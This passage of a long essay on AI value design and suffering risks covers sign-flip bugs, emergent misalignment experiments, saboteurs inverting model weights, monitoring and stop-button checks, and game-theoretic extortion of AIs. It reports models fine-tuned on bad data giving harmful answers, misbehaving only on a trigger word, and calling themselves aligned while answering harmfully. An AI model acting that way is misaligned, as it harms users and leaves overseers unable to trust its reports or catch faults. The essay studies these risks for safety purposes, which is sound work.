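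Some researchers doubt that misalignment has a single direction. They took the misalignment direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing its own misalignment direction instead cut them to 1.3%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf's four subjects all involved the same contrast between a reckless and a careful speaker. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, directions from advice-style datasets also resembled one another, but the resemblance did not extend to code. A model may contain several bad characters, and different training data may draw on different ones.

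### How close these models come to −V

Misaligned behaviour seems close to an ordinary language model when distance is measured by how much information a designer would have to add. The 6,000 coding examples contained no views about enslaving people; the model produced those from what it had already learned. The principle of separation implies that a goal without any description of torture is safer than one that contains V. If so, a model trained on a large share of everything people have written starts at a disadvantage.

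However, fine-tuning on insecure code does not produce a system that minimises V. Betley and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and it differs in several ways from that of a reversed optimiser. Most answers from the fine-tuned GPT-4o were still acceptable. Nadaf points out that the 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48. The fine-tuned models also typically continued to refuse openly harmful requests, which a system trying to make things as bad as possible would fulfil.

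The misbehaviour is also uneven. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They scored each kind by how much worse it became, as a fraction of how much worse it could have become. In the model that changed most, the score was 0.73 for false statements but only 0.18 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. A simple reversal of the model's values should have made all eight much worse. Among pairs of models with identical overall scores on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

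The models also don't behave like one consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. But when the researchers asked these last three versions a set of questions ten times each, the models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The rates were lower when each question was asked only once, so the same model often gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same question.

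It is unclear whether the effect gets stronger as models improve. Betley and colleagues found that it was strongest in OpenAI's most capable models at the time, which would be worrying if the pattern continued. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the two newest models in their test changed least, with average scores of 0.079 and 0.001 compared with 0.565 for the most susceptible model. But the model that scored 0.001 has an unusual architecture, and their fine-tuning method applied to only part of it, so it may be less robust than it looks.

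The GPT-2 model came closer to an opposite, in its own small domain, than any of these. It wrote the worst kind of text every time because reinforcement learning kept pushing it towards the bottom of a single scale. Fine-tuning on bad examples makes some characters more likely rather than pushing the model along a scale, and even villains in books and on the internet usually want money, power or revenge. Tomasik similarly argues that people's shared instincts make it hard to imagine many of them wanting as much suffering as is physically possible. Those instincts probably also limit most of the characters that a model learns from human writing, though some fictional villains do want that much suffering. None of these experiments tested whether a much more capable model could adopt such a character and pursue its aims consistently.

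### Deliberate inversion

Unlike a bug, an adversary who controls a model's weights can choose what to reverse, try again when the result is gibberish, and switch off any checks that the original developers installed. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a thief or a disloyal employee might get hold of a closed one.

Emergent misalignment makes the adversary's work easier because he does not need to describe every kind of harm he wants. It also makes him harder to catch. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can screen the training data for dangerous content, but Betley and colleagues warn that the data need not cover all the harmful behaviour that results. They also found that a model can learn to misbehave only when a trigger, such as a certain word, appears in the user's message, so ordinary testing might miss the misbehaviour. Someone who supplied some of the data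 but never touched the weights could try to exploit this.

Turning a model into a capable optimiser for −V would be much harder than making it say vile things, and the experiments on emergent misalignment do not show how to do it. Separation is a weak defence against sabotage, especially when the system is a language model that has already learned what people fear. It is more useful to keep saboteurs away from the weights and to limit what the system can do if they get them.

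### Checks compared with separation

Tomasik's proposal to have separate teams specify the utility function works only if the teams are independent. Suppose each of two teams has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reversing a sign. If their errors are unrelated, both will make the mistake about once in a million attempts. But if one error in ten comes from code or documents they share, both will make it about once in 10,000. In the GPT-2 run, the same bug affected both the reward and the penalty. If it had affected only the total, the model would have produced gibberish, which would probably have revealed the bug.

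Somebody reading a few samples during training would have caught the GPT-2 error. Ziegler and colleagues propose a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With such a mechanism, a labeller who kept seeing explicit text could have halted the run. In runs where labelling went on alongside training, labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model produced a sample, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). A labeller might still not have pulled the cord, because the instructions covered explicit text and rating it badly was part of the job. Labellers would have needed to know what the researchers expected to see.

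A stop button also depends on people noticing the fault before it does any harm. They could do so with a model that wrote short passages for labellers to rate. They would not notice in time if an AI could act on a large scale within those 30 minutes, or if it behaved well whenever it thought someone was checking. Asking the system about itself would not solve this, because half of the models that Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned described themselves as aligned while giving harmful answers.

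Looking inside the model might give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. But if Li and colleagues are right that the relevant directions vary with the training data, a monitor for one direction could miss another.

Developers have reason not to count on a quick repair after discovering a fault in a model. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to nearly eliminate GPT-4o's misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery in a smaller model, after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model could become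 misaligned again. The GPT-4o result came from different data, so this finding does not overturn it.

Separation matters when all of these checks fail. In the GPT-2 project, it would have meant enforcing the ban on explicit text outside the reward, perhaps with a separate filter. The reversed model would then have aimed for gloomy stories, but the filter would still have blocked explicit text. Checks do not alter the AI's values, so designers can use them alongside separation. The case for adding separation is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm before anyone looked at their output.

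Separation gets harder as the outcomes a filter must block get worse. A simple classifier can recognise explicit text, and reversing it would at worst produce more explicit text. A filter that blocked fates worse than death would need an accurate description of them, which is the information that separation tries to keep out of the system.

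## What a threatener gains and what a carried-out threat destroys

A sign flip requires a fault or sabotage, but extortion can work against an AI that functions exactly as its designers intended. Leverage is the most the target would give up to stop the threatener from following through, measured by the target's utility function, U. Realised harm is the damage people suffer if the threatener follows through, measured by V.

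If an AI acts on V itself, the threatener's potential gain equals the damage from carrying out the threat. To prevent an act that would lower V by 100 points, the AI would give up as much as 100 points, which is also what people would lose if the act happened. The two amounts differ only if designers make U differ from V. An AI that cared intensely about preventing something harmless would give a threatener a lot of leverage but no way to hurt anyone. If the AI were nearly indifferent to something terrible, a threatener would have little leverage but could still do terrible damage.

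### A threat as a game

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg (1968) lets the victim resist or comply, and lets the threatener accept the victim's answer or punish it. One way he describes to make a threat believable is to appear irrational.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, attaches payoffs to a game of this kind. The target first decides whether to meet a demand worth R. If it refuses, the threatener either does nothing, which leaves both sides where they started, or follows through, in which case the target loses T and the threatener loses C. Nobody would believe a threatener who was sure to lose by following through, so Baumann supposes that the threatener may have private reasons for doing it, such as a reputation to protect. The target knows only the probability *q* that the threatener has such reasons. It loses R by giving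 in and *q*T on average by refusing, so it gives in if *q*T is greater than R.

Alice's threat to press the button that destroys Bob's money fits this game. If one point stands for $100, her demand is R = 10, the harm is T = 100 and her cost is C = 5. Bob should give in if *q* is above 0.1. At *q* = 0.05, refusing costs him 5 on average, which is less than the 10 she demands, so he refuses. At *q* = 0.2, refusing would cost him 20 on average, so he pays the 10. Alice's leverage is then 20, so she could have demanded almost twice as much.

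These numbers are only an illustration. Ellsberg stressed that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and concluded that successful blackmail is an art.

### The same threat against three designs

Now suppose an AI makes Bob's decisions for him. Its designers could leave U equal to V or change U in one of two ways.

Designers could change which outcome is worst for the AI by adding a term W, so that U = V + W. W makes the AI mind some harmless event exactly as much as the original harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money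 instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the AI refuses and she goes ahead, Bob loses nothing.

Alternatively, they could blunt the threat by making the AI count the original harm as smaller than it is. *Change utility, reduce extortion* proposes one way to do this, which is to cut U off at a floor. In the table below, the blunted AI counts only 20 of the 100 points that people would lose. Alice demands 10 in every case, and she threatens to cause the harmless event when the AI has the relocated design.

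| Design | Drop in U if Alice follows through | Drop in V if Alice follows through | Result at *q* = 0.05 | Result at *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100 | 100 | AI refuses; expected harm 5 | AI pays 10 |
| Relocated | 100 | 0 | AI refuses; no harm | AI pays 10 |
| Blunted | 20 | 100 | AI refuses; expected harm 5 | AI refuses; expected harm 20 |

Relocation removes all the harm without changing Alice's leverage, the AI's choices or the payments. But it helps only when the AI refuses to pay. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann acknowledges that an AI with a surrogate goal can still lose resources to extortion, and that a malicious party can use the proceeds to become more powerful.

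Relocation also has a limited benefit in this game. The AI refuses only when the expected harm is below 10, so relocation never saves more than 10 points on average. It can save more if the AI refuses for another reason, such as a policy of never giving in to threats, an underestimate of *q*, or simultaneous threats from several extortionists it cannot all satisfy. The expected harm can then be far above the demand, and it can be enormous when T is something like a world of torture.

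Blunting cuts Alice's leverage at *q* = 0.2 from 20 to 4, which is less than her demand of 10, so the AI refuses. If she threatens anyway, people face an expected loss of 20, when they would have lost only 10 by giving in. The blunted AI gives in only if *q* is above 0.5, so when *q* is between 0.1 and 0.5, it refuses demands that the people it serves would rather meet.

Blunting also distorts decisions that have nothing to do with threats. Suppose an accident has a 20% chance of causing the same harm, and a precaution that costs 10 would prevent it. The unmodified AI takes the precaution, and so does the relocated one, because V is still part of its U. The blunted AI values the precaution at only 4, so it doesn't take it.

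### How the threatener responds to blunting

The case for blunting is that Alice may foresee the refusal and never make the threat, which would save Bob the 10 points he would otherwise lose. At *q* = 0.2, people lose 10 points per threat if the AI is unmodified and an average of 20 if it is blunted, so blunting is better if more than half of the threateners give up. At *q* = 0.4, the average loss from a refused threat is 40, so more than three-quarters would have to give up.

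Threateners could also ask for less. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser writes that in disputes between states, larger demands carry a greater risk of war. Baumann's 2019 model includes a rough formula for the payment the two sides would settle on, R = α(T − C)/2, where α is a number between 0 and 1 for the threat's credibility. If α is 0.2, the payment is 9.5 for the unmodified AI and only 1.5 for the blunted one, because blunting lowers T to 20. Blunting looks excellent here because the formula assumes that the two sides always reach an agreement, but the danger of blunting is that they may not.

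Better prediction might remove that danger. *Research priorities for preventing threats* raises the possibility that a threatener with perfect foresight would never need to follow through, because it would only threaten targets it foresaw would give in. A commenter on the page replied that the threatener could deliberately avoid finding out how the target would respond and commit itself to threatening regardless. The commitment would be credible because the threatener had never looked at the target's code. *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves open whether better prediction favours the threatener or the target, even if each can simulate the other perfectly.

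Baumann sees another risk in any change that makes threats less profitable. Threateners lose from it, so they may punish the target to discourage such changes. They would attack the target's original goal, since that is what it cares about when it decides whether to change. Baumann allows that a firm commitment never to give in might still be worthwhile, but he suggests adding a surrogate goal, the harmless kind that relocation uses, before trying anything that threateners would resent.

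Relocation gives Alice no such grievance, because she can extract as much as before. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an advantage over committing an AI never to give in. They also point out that relocation does not require designers to judge whether Alice is likely to make a threat, whereas the value of blunting depends entirely on that judgement.

### What makes extortion attractive

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes a threat with three ratios, and Alice's original threat scores well on each:

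- **The threatener's gain against her loss.** Alice gains 10 if Bob pays and loses 5 if she follows through, a ratio of 2.
- **The target's cost of giving in against the extra cost of refusal.** Bob loses 10 if he pays and a further 90 if he refuses and she follows through, a ratio of about 0.11.
- **The harm to the target against the cost to the threatener.** Bob loses 100 and Alice loses 5, a ratio of 20.

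Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the ratio for the target's choice is below 1 and the other two are above 1. His example of one unfavourable ratio being enough to prevent this is the Cold War, when nobody could sensibly demand money under threat of a nuclear attack because the threatener had too much to lose. Relocation leaves all the ratios unchanged, provided that Alice loses the same 5 points from the harmless event. Blunting raises the ratio for the target's choice to 10/10, or 1, the point at which Baumann expects extortion to stop working well.

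Bob could instead change Alice's incentives with a counterthreat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives him a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat now costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. Her ratio of gain to loss falls from 2 to 0.4, so the threat is much less attractive. But if she carries it out anyway, the harm is larger than before. The economist Kenneth Boulding argues in *Perspectives on Violence* that counterthreats are stable in the short run but must eventually break down.

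A target also has to consider that paying may attract other extortionists. If paying Alice leads one more extortionist to make the same demand, and Bob pays again, giving in costs him 20 instead of 10. At *q* = 0.2, he would then gain nothing by paying. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) uses this reputation effect to explain why states often fail when they threaten much weaker ones. A weak state that gives in may invite further demands, so it resists unless the stronger state asks for less or offers something in return.

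A threatener can also gain from having an audience. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets who has to show he will follow through even when it is risky or expensive. Carrying out one threat may persuade the others to pay. This could be a problem for relocation, because ruining somebody's business probably makes a stronger impression on the other nineteen than burning money.

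### Threateners who want the harm itself

Relocation works only if the threatener chose the harm because the target minds it. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge calls such threats contrived in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), and uses the idea to explain why the law condemns some threats to do lawful things but permits others.

Boulding calls it malevolence when a party gains from seeing the target worse off. Such a party gains nothing from a harmless substitute, and blunting does not stop it either, because it does not want a payment. Protection has to come from other measures, such as keeping it from getting the means to cause the harm.

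Many real threateners probably have mixed motives. Negative advertisements cost Alice money, but if she competes with Bob, they may also win her some customers. Suppose the campaign costs her 5 and brings in 3, for a net cost of 2. Burning the money would cost her the full 5, so she would rather threaten the advertisements, even though the AI minds both equally.

### What the threatener believes, and whom she threatens

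The AI's values affect Alice's choice of threat only through her beliefs about them. If Bob's AI really cares about burned money but she thinks this is a trick, she will threaten the advertisements, and the outcome is the same as for the unmodified AI. If she wrongly believes that it cares, she will threaten to burn money, and the AI can refuse without any harm to Bob. Baumann therefore considers whether it might be better just to pretend that the AI cares. But Alice might see through the pretence and go back to threatening what Bob values.

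Mistaken beliefs do more harm when the AI is blunted. If Alice does not know that the AI is blunted, she expects it to pay 10 at *q* = 0.2 and makes the threat. The AI refuses, and Bob faces an expected loss of 20. Blunting an AI in secret therefore makes it refuse threats but does not deter them.

Even if Alice believes everything she should, she may have no preference between the two targets of the relocated design. If she picks one by tossing a coin, half of the expected harm remains. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest combining relocation with a little blunting, by making the AI slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. The drawback is that if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, the AI responds differently from how Bob would have wanted.

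Alice can also bypass the AI and threaten Bob directly. Bob acts on V, so at *q* = 0.2 he would give her the 10 points. She has a reason to do this if the AI is blunted, because it will not give her the points. She has less reason if the AI is relocated, because she can get as much from it as from Bob. Bob could put whatever she wants under the AI's sole control, so that he has nothing to hand over, but he would still suffer if she carried out the threat.

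Baumann thinks that people like Bob would find it hard to adopt a surrogate goal themselves, because it is hard to change one's values on purpose, but that a whole society might be able to instil an arbitrary goal in its next generation. He also wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books already work this way, with the symbol standing in for the country or religion, though he calls this debatable. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists the psychological question as open.

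### Changing the target or changing the threatener

Relocation and blunting both alter the target, while counterthreats, laws against extortion and AIs built never to threaten anyone act on the threatener. In *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures*, Baumann argues that the two approaches are about equally important unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. He compares them to two ways of saving lives in a war by influencing ordinary soldiers, which are teaching them to avoid being killed and persuading them to kill less. Every death has one killer and one victim, so total expected kills equal total expected deaths. For a soldier picked at random, preventing either does the same amount of good. The same holds for an agent picked at random that might make threats or receive them.

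However, AI designers do not influence agents at random. If most of the harm comes from a few badly designed AIs whose makers will not listen to anyone, careful designers can do more by improving how their own systems respond to threats. If it is easy to stop powerful AIs from making threats, for example with tripwires that detect an attempt, working on potential threateners may do more good. Baumann also considers that a superintelligent AI might work out for itself how to respond to threats. In that case, the most important thing would be that powerful future actors have no inclination to make them.

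## Positive-only, suffering-focused and balanced values compared

The most thorough way to weaken threats of torture is to leave suffering out of U. The AI would then value only happiness, and reversing its goal would make it minimize happiness but not seek suffering. If *h* is the total happiness in a world and *s* is the total suffering, balanced values are *h* − *s*, suffering-focused values are −*s*, and positive-only values are *h*.

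The table below uses invented amounts of happiness and suffering, which make balanced values match V in the four-outcome example. The flourishing world contains a little suffering, and nobody in the world of torture is ever happy.

| Outcome | h | s | Balanced (h − s) | Suffering-focused (−s) | Positive-only (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing world | 102 | 2 | 100 | −2 | 102 |
| Present world | 15 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 15 |
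| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World of torture | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

An AI might maximise one of these functions as its designers intended, minimise it because of a sign flip, or face an extortionist who threatens to lower it.

| Values | If the AI maximises them | If the AI minimises them | Strongest threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Vast happiness, with suffering only where it brings more happiness than it costs | As much suffering as possible | Torture |
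| Suffering-focused | No suffering, most simply an empty world | As much suffering as possible | Torture, but never painless death |
| Positive-only | Vast happiness, whatever the suffering | Probably an empty world | Destroying all happiness |

### The moral views behind the functions

Balanced values are a simple form of classical utilitarianism. Sotala and Gloor explain that, on this view, 10^20 happy lives may be as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. A classical utilitarian could therefore accept astronomical numbers of suffering people if this were unavoidable in creating an even larger number of happy ones. Critics question the premise that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, finds little to justify it in the classic defences by Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick.

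Taken literally, −s is negative utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative. The empty world therefore ranks highest, and R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that such a view would favour painlessly killing everyone. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Toby Ord (2013) points out that the theory has remarkably little support among philosophers and calls it a non-starter. In a reply to Ord, the Center for Reducing Suffering lists philosophers who accept some moral asymmetry between suffering and happiness, including G. E. Moore and Karl Popper, and argues that this position is more common than strict symmetry. Both claims may be right, because a person can give suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness.

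Simon Knutsson calls a negative view "weak" if it gives weight to both happiness and suffering and "strong" if it counts only suffering. The simplest weak view is h − ks, where k is greater than 1. With the numbers above, the present world is no better than an empty one at k = 3, while the flourishing world stays better than an empty one until k reaches 51. Knutsson and Vinding describe variants that count other bad things, such as injustice. Some views don't fit a weighted sum, such as the Asymmetry in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

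Ordinary intuitions do not settle how much weight suffering should get relative to happiness. In a 2022 study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, participants judged that creating a happy person was about as good as creating an unhappy one was bad. But on average they also thought a population needs considerably more happiness than suffering to be good overall.

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik notes that giving an AI positive-only values would keep the chance of creating happiness without the danger that the AI would optimise for suffering if its values were reversed. He adds, with a smiley, that this may be the only good argument for strict positive utilitarianism, the view that only happiness matters. Designers could accept the argument without believing the view, because the AI's utility function (U) does not have to equal their own values (V).

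### What a reversed AI would do

Reversing either balanced or suffering-focused values produces a universe with as much suffering as possible. Tomasik points out that classical and negative utilitarian values have the same worst outcome, so negative utilitarians would not reduce the danger by giving an AI classical utilitarian values. Weak negative views, which score an outcome as h − ks (happiness minus k times suffering), also have this worst outcome, since the score is lowest when suffering is at its maximum and nobody is happy, whatever the value of k.

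Under positive-only values, an empty world and a world of torture tie for worst because both score 0. An AI with these values reversed would probably still choose the empty world, because tortured people might have moments of relief or hope, and killing everyone is the easiest and surest way to prevent any happiness.

The reversed AI might still cause suffering as a by-product. Sotala and Gloor describe how a superintelligent AI could build worker robots or other subagents that feel pain, if pain were the most efficient way to control them. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions such as joy build up skills and social ties. An AI that wanted obedient workers might therefore give them negative emotions and few positive ones. A reversed positive-only AI would have an extra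 reason to do this, since joy in its workers would count against its goal but pain would not.

Balanced values with a floor would protect people less well than positive-only values, under which extra suffering never helps a reversed AI. Suppose U is h − s when that is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The empty world and the world of torture again tie at the bottom. But if a reversed AI suspected that some happy people had survived beyond its reach, it could create suffering elsewhere to offset their happiness and bring U down to 0.

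### The one-in-a-million estimate

Leaving suffering out of U has a cost when the AI works properly and a benefit when its goal reverses. Tomasik's one-in-a-million estimate weighs the two. Let M be the most suffering that the reachable universe could contain, and suppose that it will contain only a small fraction of this, dM, if the AI is indifferent to suffering. A concern for suffering that works properly removes at most dM. A concern that reverses, which happens with probability p, raises the total to M. The expected change in suffering is

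p(M − dM) − (1 − p)dM = (p − d)M

The concern therefore increases expected suffering whenever p is greater than d, which Tomasik supposes to be about one in a million.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for happiness. If the future will by default contain only a millionth of the possible happiness, an AI that values happiness could add almost all of that possible happiness, while an AI with that value reversed could remove only the millionth. The value is then worth including unless the chance of a reversal is above 999,999 in a million. Tomasik makes the same point about paperclips. Most futures contain very few of them, so an AI that switched from maximising paperclips to minimising them would destroy hardly any.

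The result does not depend on a suffering-focused morality. Someone whose V is h − s faces the same threshold when choosing between U = h − s and U = h, provided both AIs would create the same amount of happiness. The threshold also depends on several other assumptions.

A small d is plausible for today's universe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide argues that there is little suffering now compared with what there could be, because there is no sign that any civilisation has settled space on a large scale and filled it with sentient minds. But d in the formula describes a future run by a powerful AI that is indifferent to suffering. If that AI relied on suffering workers and produced a thousandth of the maximum possible suffering, concern for suffering would be worth including unless the chance of a reversal was above 1 in 1,000.

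The estimate also assumes that a reversed AI would reach the maximum. If obstacles or mistakes limited it to a thousandth of M, and d were still one in a million, the threshold would again be 1 in 1,000. Other corrections lower the threshold. A working concern for suffering might remove only half of the default suffering, which would halve the threshold. Concern for suffering also gives extortionists something to threaten, a risk that the formula leaves out.

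Nobody knows p well enough to say whether it is above or below the threshold. Participants in the forum discussion of sign-flip bugs gave estimates both above and below one in a million. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can research these questions, and that wider public concern helps produce such people. He is less sure about writing that concern explicitly into an AI. The distinction seems right, because a person's concern for suffering is much harder to reverse than a line of code.

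### Threats against each set of values

Suppose an AI runs the flourishing world, and an extortionist has a one in ten chance of carrying out his threat if it refuses his demand. A balanced AI expects to lose 20 points by refusing if he threatens torture, and 10 if he threatens to kill everyone. A positive-only AI expects to lose 10.2 in either case. The figures are comparable because both functions give one point for each unit of happiness. A threat of torture therefore gives the extortionist about half as much leverage over the positive-only AI as over the balanced one.

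The gap grows if U gives torture more weight, because a positive-only AI can never lose more than the happiness at stake. But the happiness at stake could include all the happiness the AI ever expects to create, so a believable threat to destroy that happiness would still win large concessions.

The extortionist can threaten a positive-only AI with extinction instead of torture, since its values rate the two as equally bad and killing people usually takes fewer resources than keeping them alive in agony. If the AI refuses and he carries out the threat, people lose 100 points by V instead of 200.

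Positive-only values also change what the extortionist needs to make a threat. He can threaten a positive-only AI only if he is able to harm people who are happy or would otherwise become so, and a powerful AI may be able to protect them. He can threaten a balanced or suffering-focused AI by using his own resources to create new minds in pain. A positive-only AI would ignore that threat, so he would have less reason to make it. If he created the minds anyway, nobody would have bargained to prevent their suffering.

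Suffering-focused values are the most exposed to such tactics. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety check, and they warn against choosing the reduction of suffering. In a world with several superintelligent AIs, the others could create large amounts of suffering to coerce the one with that goal. Tomasik describes a similar incentive among humans. Some Buddhist organisations order birds in bulk to release them, and hunters wait to catch the freed birds and start again. If nobody cared about animals, there would be no market for these releases, although Tomasik presumes that this concern still reduces more suffering than it creates.

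An extortionist can't gain leverage over a suffering-focused AI by threatening to kill people painlessly, because the AI scores an empty world at 0 and a flourishing world at −2. For the same reason, the AI wouldn't try to save those people, so its resistance to this threat hardly makes it safe.

How much people gain when an extortionist threatens death instead of torture depends on how heavily V weighs suffering. Suppose 99 of 100 units of resources produce one unit of happiness each, and extortionists spend the last one on carrying out threats. If that unit creates one unit of suffering, the total is 98 on balanced values but −1 if suffering counts 100 times as much. If it instead destroys one unit of happiness, the total is 98 on both. The switch therefore gains 99 units on the suffering-focused values and nothing on balanced ones. In practice, though, one unit of resources might destroy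 far more than one unit of happiness.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* similarly argues that if bads weigh much more than goods, threats that use up even a small fraction of resources could destroy most of the long-run future's value. The same is true of some views that add up goods and bads separately and limit each total, because a large civilisation might reach both limits and end up with zero at best. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Positive-only values offer little protection against that loss, because the AI would still give up resources to save the happiness it values.

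### What a positive-only AI would allow

A positive-only AI would prefer a world with 103 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering to the flourishing world, which has 102 of happiness and 2 of suffering. Under balanced values, the first world scores −897. The AI would make this choice even when working exactly as its designers specified.

Sotala and Gloor imagine games in which players act as heroes in vast simulated wars against sentient characters. In today's computer games, one player may kill thousands of opponents. A positive-only AI might promote such games because it would count the players' enjoyment and ignore the characters' pain. It would also not object to giving every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, which Sotala and Gloor think would practically guarantee that some people used theirs for cruelty. The AI would intervene only if it could make the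 victims happy, or if they would have been happy without the cruelty.

A positive-only AI would also be indifferent to the suffering of its workers. Nick Bostrom has suggested that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones. If so, a balanced AI would use such workers only if the happiness they made possible outweighed their suffering, but a positive-only AI would use them for any gain in happiness.

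The difference might be less obvious in everyday circumstances. People in pain are usually less happy, so a positive-only AI would have reason to cure diseases and prevent assaults. But it would stop caring about anyone who had no prospect of happiness. Its values would therefore do more harm in a system that governed a civilisation and decided which minds should exist than in one with a limited job.

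Positive-only values would also do badly in MisconfiguredMinds, the near miss in which an AI fills the universe with minds that it wrongly believes are happy. Tomasik considers suffering-focused values safest here, because an AI that only wanted to prevent suffering would have no reason to create those minds. Balanced values might also do better than positive-only ones. Suppose each new mind has one unit of happiness and three of suffering. A balanced AI that measured both correctly would stop making them, while a positive-only AI would continue. If neither AI could detect the suffering, both would continue.

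Suffering-focused values still lead to the worst possible outcome if their sign is flipped, and they would favour an empty world even if nothing went wrong. So none of the three functions is safest against every error.

### Does the idea need a natural zero?

In *Don't even think about hell*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article, one participant objected to this approach, comparing Yudkowsky's proposals to making the AI a positive utilitarian and doubting that there is a zero point between positive and negative value. Since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, calling some values positive seems meaningless.

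Positive-only values move the world of torture up the ranking, level with the empty world, so that no world ranks below the empty one. This holds on any scale that preserves the ranking, so it needs no natural zero. The objection would succeed if the proposal only rescaled V, because rescaling leaves torture at the bottom.

Calculating h poses a related problem, because the AI has to separate a mind's good experiences from its bad ones to decide which count as happiness. One intuitive test is whether the mind would rather prolong the experience or end it. On Epicurean and some Buddhist views, happiness is the absence of suffering, which makes it harder to count one without the other.

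Recent work on language models bears on whether anyone could measure such a line. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations, written as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. They fitted a utility scale to the choices of 56 models and located a zero point between good and bad experiences. Models also tried to end bad experiences when they could. Separate happiness ratings from 1 to 7 had an average correlation of 0.47 with the choices across 42 models, and the correlation was higher in larger models.

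Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, doubts that such tests measure anything like pleasure and pain. A model might pick a conversation because it prefers that conversation or judges it better, or because it is playing a cheerful assistant. Even if the zero point is real, it concerns a model's answers about its own conversations, whereas an AI that maximised happiness would have to set a zero point for every kind of mind.

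Protection against a sign flip does not depend on drawing the line between happiness and suffering accurately. An AI that drew it too low would count mild misery as happiness and might fill the universe with mildly miserable lives, while one that drew it too high would ignore modest pleasures. After a sign flip, either AI would try to remove whatever it had been counting as happiness, and would gain nothing by making anyone suffer.

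## Adding a harmless worst outcome

Positive-only values stop a reversed AI from seeking suffering, but an AI that works correctly then ignores suffering too. In a discussion that Baumann quotes, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked if designers could avoid this trade-off with a utility function that gives good outcomes when an AI maximises it and no bad ones when an AI minimises it.

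Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered that there is. His function scores one excellent world, B1, at 1, a different excellent world, B2, at −1, and every other world at 0. An AI that maximises the function builds B1, and a reversed AI builds B2, so people do well either way.

Armstrong added that this depends on which probabilistic combinations of worlds the AI can bring about. The AI's expected score is the probability of B1 minus the probability of B2, so every other world scores 0. Suppose one plan has a 60% chance of B1 and a 40% chance of torture, while another has a 50% chance of B1 and a 50% chance of leaving the present world as it is. The AI picks the first plan because it scores 0.6 and the second scores 0.5. A plan that made B1 and B2 equally likely would score 0, the same as guaranteed torture. The answer is therefore safe only for an AI that can produce either world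 almost at will.

Armstrong also suggested a version that keeps the whole ranking. Let G be V rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let X be some trivial feature of the world, such as the position of a switch, that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. The AI maximises X × G.

| Outcome | Score with the switch at 1 | Score with the switch at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing world | 1 | −1 |
| Present world | 0.55 | −0.55 |
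| Empty world | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| World of torture | 0 | 0 |

A reversed AI would turn the switch to −1 and build the flourishing world, because −1 is the lowest score available. This also works under uncertainty, since the AI tries to raise the expected value of G whichever way the switch points. But the design depends on the switch. If somebody jammed it at −1, a correctly working AI would create a world of torture, because that would earn the highest score left, 0.

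Both versions also require the AI to know what people value in enough detail to identify the worst world, so they protect against a reversed sign but not against a saboteur who uses that knowledge.

### Yudkowsky's piece of paper

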